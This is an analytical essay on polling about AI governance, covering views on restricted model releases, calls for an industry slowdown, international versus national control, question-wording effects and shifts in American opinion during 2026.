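No published poll appears to have asked what people thought of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April. The AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey describes the release but gives no results about it. In that survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. Most people therefore favor caution about releases in general, but they might still object that Anthropic chose which organizations could fix their software first and left everyone else exposed for longer.

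The polling on Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands is a poor substitute, because party loyalty affected the answers so much.

In September, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow frontier AI until they can credibly control their models. According to Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside companies, common industry standards that could hold back unsafe models, and international cooperation that includes China. OpenAI and Musk endorsed the proposal. Because it called for joint restraint, supporting it doesn't imply support for a company that stops alone.

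Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults in a survey that ended on September 20. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. A majority, 55%, said a slowdown would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The reported questions don't distinguish a slowdown by one company from one by all of them, or cover what people thought of the companies for proposing it.

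People had reasons to be suspicious of the call for a slowdown. In a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of young Americans published a few weeks earlier, more than three-quarters didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Ramos welcomes the appeal but thinks it could be an attempt to get ahead of government regulation. She argues that a call from a government would dispel this mistrust. That is plausible for people who think companies always act for profit, but many Americans also distrust the government on AI, and some of them would suspect it of a different motive.

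Ramos also asks whether American antitrust law would block developers from agreeing to slow down, since competitors that agree to restrict production can look like a cartel. If it did, a developer that wanted to slow down would have to do so alone or wait for a government to permit or order a joint slowdown. The public's view of unilateral restraint would then matter a good deal.

### An experiment that would isolate acting alone

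If an experiment told half of its respondents that a company delayed a model by itself, and the other half that it did so together with its rivals, it would be hard to tell why one group approved more. Readers of the joint version would learn that the rivals are also waiting, that other experts think the model is dangerous, and that the delay probably isn't a trick to win customers. Any of these could raise their approval.

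A better design would start with a fixed story. A developer finds that its new model can break into hospital computers, and it keeps the model back for six months. A computer would then set three details at random, independently of each other:

| Detail | One version | Other version | Concern it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company asked hospitals and foreign governments, and most agreed | The company asked nobody outside | Others had no say |
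| Money | The delay cost the company $200 million | The delay earned the company $200 million | It may be serving itself |
| Rivals | Its two main rivals kept similar models back for the same six months | Its rivals released similar models | Rivals may not follow |

Among people who read that the rivals also waited, half would be told that the three companies had signed an agreement, and half that each had decided separately. The model, the delay, the money and the rivals' behavior would be the same in both versions. Any difference in approval would therefore come from the agreement itself, which is as close as a survey can get to isolating the effect of acting alone. The story has to be in the past tense so that readers don't assume a signed agreement would last longer than separate decisions.

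A second group would read about a company that released the model instead, with the details changed to fit, and a third about a country that slowed down all its developers. If worry about rivals drives people's reactions, what the rivals did should strongly affect views of the delay but hardly affect views of the release. If consent matters most, the consultation should raise approval of the release more than approval of the delay.

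Everyone would say whether the decision was right and whether the company or country should have been free to make it alone. The two answers could easily differ, since someone may be glad that a developer held back a dangerous model but alarmed that nobody could have forced it to.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of the agreement on approval of the delay, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each version, or roughly 6,300 in all, because only half of the readers see rivals that wait. Testing the release and the country's slowdown would each require about 6,300 more. It would also be worth running the experiment in the United States, China and a country with no frontier developers, such as Kenya. Americans and Chinese would be judging companies that their own governments can restrain, but Kenyans have no vote in the decisions.

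## How far the answers depend on the wording and on stated costs

Americans put an international body first in one survey about advanced AI, but in another they picked independent experts more than twice as often as an international body. The table compares how five surveys asked Americans about international control, in order of date.

| Survey | Verb | Label for the international option | Choices allowed | How the option did |
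|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues (RAND), March–April 2025 | Manage and operate | Multinational partnership | One of seven | Among the top two named options, behind "none of the above" |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Determine whether and how to develop | International scientific organizations | Unclear | First |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | Regulate | International level | One of two proposals, nine times | No clear effect (+0.4 points) |
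| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate | Other countries | One of two | 51% to 49% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate | International organization, such as one run by the United Nations | Three | 21% |

Much of the apparent sharp drop in support over these eighteen months probably comes from how the pollsters asked. The wording changed every time, and in June 2026 voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll still favored coordinating with allies on AI standards by about two to one.

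### What could explain the differences

Allowing three choices instead of one can't explain the international organization's poor result in Navigator's poll. Second and third choices can only add to an institution's share. With a single choice, the same respondents would have given the organization 21% at most.

The verb in the question doesn't explain all the differences between surveys. Navigator's survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's both asked about regulating AI, yet Americans were indifferent to the international option in one and ranked it well behind experts in the other. The verb may still have raised support for scientists in the Future of Life Institute's survey, because deciding whether to build superhuman AI sounds more like a job for scientists than writing the rules for it.

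The independent experts on Navigator's list may also have drawn support away from the international organization, although respondents could pick three options and so didn't have to choose between the two. The Future of Life Institute also listed independent scientific organizations, and international organizations still came first.

Support for international control varied with how the international option was described. Americans were close to indifferent when the wording was just "international" or "other countries". The option did well when it consisted of scientists and badly when the example was the United Nations.

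The international option in a survey by Just Capital also mentioned experts. When asked who should monitor AI safety, 13% of respondents chose an international board of industry experts, fewer than chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (23%) or a coalition of AI companies (18%). Mentioning experts was evidently not enough to make an international body popular. Perhaps the experts have to be scientists, or at least come from outside the industry.

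The results also depend on whether people could reject every option. RAND and Navigator offered "none", while Fox News reported choices between two alternatives, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. People without a view who have to choose between two answers tend to split fairly evenly, which pulls the result toward 50%. The differing number of options also makes the rows hard to compare, since 51% is nearly an even split between two options but would be a large share on a list of seven.

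The Future of Life Institute and Navigator asked their questions a year apart, about different decisions and with different alternatives, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of the word "scientific". Nobody has varied that word while keeping the rest of the question the same.

### How a list can change the winner

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, without including independent experts or an international body as options. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation.

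The industry was the single answer voters chose most often for who should regulate AI, but three of the other answers were parts of government, and together they got 61%. If the list had offered only "government" and "the industry", voters would probably have chosen government by about two to one. Six months later, the AI Policy Institute offered roughly that choice, and respondents preferred government by more than two to one.

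The way a poll divides its answer options can change how popular any proposed decision-maker appears. International control could look unpopular if a poll lists the United Nations, a treaty organization and a scientific agency separately, but popular if it lists only "international cooperation", even when both questions are fair.

People's answers can also depend on the example they have in mind. In the July 2023 survey in which 41% of American voters preferred international regulation, 60% supported it for AI in military applications such as nuclear weapons, according to the review by Dreksler and colleagues. The date and sample were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents showed no clear preference for international rules even on warfare. The need for an agreement may be more obvious for nuclear weapons than for the drones and missile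 systems in their questionnaire.

### Support when people hear the costs

Most polls ask people whether they want something without telling them what they would have to give up. Fathom, the AI governance nonprofit whose trust ratings appeared earlier, tried to fix this in its third survey.

Fathom's surveys in 2024 and autumn 2025 mostly established a baseline, including how much people used AI and whom they trusted. In both, Americans wanted guardrails but had little confidence that government or industry would provide them. In early 2026, Fathom asked respondents to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI. It then restated the principles with costs attached, and then asked respondents to choose between principles that could conflict.

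Stating a cost did little to reduce support for the most popular principles. Support for accountability was 87% "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and support for verifying that AI is safe was 86% even if it slowed innovation. Fathom reports these figures as total importance, which combines "very important" with weaker answers, so some people may have become less enthusiastic without changing the total.

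The choices between principles produced smaller majorities, and sometimes none:

| First option | Second option | Result | Chose neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure work keeps its meaning and economic security | Let market forces decide | 66% to 23% | 11% |
| Share decisions about AI | Leave decisions to companies | 53% to 35% | 12% |
| Public AI infrastructure | Private companies | 50% to 37% | 13% |
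| International coordination on AGI | Full US control of its own course | 49% to 41% | 10% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. When asked without any trade-off, 83% of Americans supported slowing its development until people understand the risks better. But only 49% chose international coordination over full American control, and support for coordination was lower still when Fathom said that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. Republicans were the only group that preferred national control.

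If the same people answered both questions, at least 34% (83 + 51 − 100) wanted a slowdown but did not choose coordination. Some may want the United States to slow down whatever others do. Many probably hadn't thought about how a slowdown would happen until Fathom asked.

Among respondents who chose a side, coordination won by about 54% to 46%. That is close to the Fox News result, even though Fathom's question mentioned AGI and the Fox News question mentioned AI regulation in general.

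However, the drawbacks in Fathom's survey weren't equally hard to accept. Respondents could support accountability knowing that the burden would fall on companies, while coordination would limit their own country's freedom to act. A harder test of support for accountability would have been to tell respondents that chatbots would become more expensive or that useful products would arrive years late.

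One result suggests that the 86% support for safety testing is less firm than it looks. Child safety was the top principle, yet the public split when Fathom asked whether companies should have to verify that an AI product is safe for children before launch, or could release it sooner and monitor it afterwards. Both options offered children some protection, so people disagreed about when the check should happen, which is also a central question about releasing a frontier model.

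Support for checks before release may depend heavily on what people think would happen without them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which found strong support for review before release, the alternative was to rely mostly on companies' own tests. Fathom's alternative included continuous monitoring, which sounds much safer. This difference may explain why the split in Fathom's results seems to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's finding.

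Fathom also has an interest in the results. It describes its mission as building "a governance architecture for the AI century", so high support for verification helps its case, and it chose which costs to mention. The finding that Americans' support for international coordination weakens when they are told the costs is easier to trust, since the Fox News poll found much the same.

Hearing objections doesn't always reduce support for international control. The University of Maryland gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking their opinion, and experts from each side check the material. In 2024, after this process, 81% of Americans favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support later fell to 74%, with almost no difference between the parties.

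This is far more support than Fathom's respondents gave coordination, even though an agency that enforces a treaty would constrain the United States more. People may accept that loss of control because the treaty would also constrain US rivals. But the proposal combined a ban with an agency to enforce it, so people who mainly wanted the ban may have accepted the agency to get it.

### Opinions people form on the spot

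Many people have never considered who should approve a frontier model. They usually answer anyway, and pollsters can detect this in several ways.

Survey respondents tend to agree with almost any proposal that sounds sensible. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% said Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control. But few of the same voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to mandatory safety standards. These answers are consistent, since standards could require an off switch, but they show that agreement with a principle reveals little about which policy people would choose.

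In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of people working in AI supported unrestricted development, and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group. At least a few must therefore have supported both, although the two positions are hard to reconcile.

A pollster can test whether people simply like to agree by reversing the statement. If they do, they should also agree that AI needs no regulation. In an October 2022 global survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 71% disagreed with that statement, so the wish for regulation is mostly real. None of the surveys described here included a similar test for questions about who should do the regulating.

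The habit of agreeing with statements may also inflate some of the correlations between attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and how far they agreed that their country should cooperate on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. The correlation between these answers was 0.23, about twice the correlation between support for regulation and seeing AI as a risk (0.11). People who favor cooperation may well favor regulation too, but the first two questions both used an agree-or-disagree scale, while the question about risk used a different one. Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both of the first two questions.

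Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the experiment higher than respondents elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to how people use rating scales rather than to greater enthusiasm. They therefore rely mainly on the forced choices, where even someone who rates every proposal a 6 has to pick one of two.

The share of "don't know" answers also suggests that people have firmer views on whether to regulate AI than on who should do it. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found just 1% of Americans unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. But in Just Capital's survey 20% were unsure who should monitor AI safety, and in Verasight's 35% were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say. Pollsters differ in how prominently they offer "not sure", which could account for some of the gap, but the gap is probably too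 wide for that to explain all of it.

A high "don't know" rate is useful information, but a survey that gives respondents no easy way to say they are undecided can produce a misleadingly low one.

### People who aren't reading closely

Other respondents may have an opinion but answer without reading the question. To find them, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people about their main news sources and included an instruction to tick only radio and TikTok, regardless of their actual sources. About 39% failed this check, ranging from 28.5% in South Africa to 52.6% in India, with 43.5% in the United States.

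People who failed the attention check may still have given meaningful answers elsewhere, because someone can skim a long paragraph about news and still read three short rows about regulation. But careless answers could have hidden a real American preference for international rules. Even if every American who failed the check had answered at random, the effect among the others would be 0.4 ÷ 0.565 ≈ 0.7 percentage points, far below the British figure of 3.4. The same Americans also favored safety over innovation by 16.8 points, so many of them must have read at least some of the questions.

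A short calculation shows why the pull of the first proposal, which respondents chose 55.8% of the time, doesn't bias the results. Consider only pairs in which one proposal was international and the other national. The international one won about 52.6% of these overall. If being first adds 5.8 points and being second subtracts 5.8, the calculation is:

- international proposal first: 52.6 + 5.8 = 58.4%
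- international proposal second: 52.6 − 5.8 = 46.8%
- average of the two: 52.6%

The advantage of coming first helps national proposals just as often, so it cancels out.

The tendency to pick the first proposal may still make preferences look weaker than they are. If some respondents picked it automatically and everyone else picked first and second equally often, a total of 55.8% for the first proposal would mean that about 11.6% of choices were automatic (11.6 + 88.4 ÷ 2 = 55.8). Those choices contain no information about international rules, so excluding them would raise the average effect across the seven countries from 2.9 points to about 3.3 (2.9 ÷ 0.884). This correction is small and doesn't favor either side.

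Some people also skip questions or leave lists blank in AI surveys because they are distracted, not because they are distrustful or have thought about the question and have no opinion. In the 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, GovAI found that failing to select items from a list was associated with finishing the survey unusually quickly or slowly. Half of the respondents finished within 13 minutes, but the average was 105, presumably because some people left the survey open and came back much later.

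### Inconsistent views are not always weak ones

Dreksler and colleagues reviewed recent polling from around the world and built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They conclude that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views on AI, and that small changes in terminology can produce very different answers.

In May 2023, 64% of British adults expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% worried about its effect on their own current job. A person can reasonably hold both views, even though the national figures look inconsistent. A nurse, for example, may expect call centers to close without worrying about their own job.

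In September 2023, 64% of British adults thought governments internationally were doing too little to regulate AI, while 58% in a survey cited in the same review doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. If both figures are representative, at least 22% (64 + 58 − 100) wanted more international action and doubted it would succeed. These people might strongly support a treaty but abandon it at the first report of cheating, even if they still wanted an international agreement.

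Researchers can tell a firm preference from a weak one only by asking the same people again. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI, and different pollsters' questions often vary too much to combine into a trend.

### Whether opinion has moved

A few organizations repeat their questions, and their results show that Americans were becoming more negative about AI well before the warnings of autumn 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the later figure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late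 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Demand for government action was already high and changed less. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of respondents who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. With about 1,300 people in each survey, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Independent experts ranked first for trust in all three of Fathom's surveys, but views of companies and government have shifted. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters named big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35% in 2019, while the share naming big government fell from 58% to 47%. The question doesn't mention AI safety, and people who fear one institution more don't necessarily want the other in charge. Even so, the change suggests that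 general suspicion of companies and government can shift a lot within a few years.

Since 2023, Fox News has found a steady overall level of doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI, but in February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) showed that the parties had changed places on this question. Many of these answers probably depend on who is president, so they could reverse again after the 2028 election.

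Navigator Research has the best comparison of opinion before and after the autumn warnings. Earlier in 2026, it found that 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. In its October survey, a few weeks after AI executives had called for a slowdown, 66% did. Support rose by 11 points among Democrats, from 63% to 74%, but by only two among Republicans and four among independents. The share who trusted neither party on AI, or were unsure which to trust, fell from about 52% to 44%, and almost all of the movement was toward the Democrats.

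The warnings may have caused some of this, but the midterm campaign was also under way. Worry about the pace of AI seems to have changed less. In January, about six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In October, 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times said AI was developing too fast. The questions and samples differ, so the small rise may not be real.

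None of these comparisons shows whether people changed their minds about who should decide. No pollster appears to have asked Americans the same question about this before and after September, let alone asked the same people both times. If the warnings had the same effect as perceived risk in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they would have increased demand for restrictions but left opinion about who should impose them largely unchanged.
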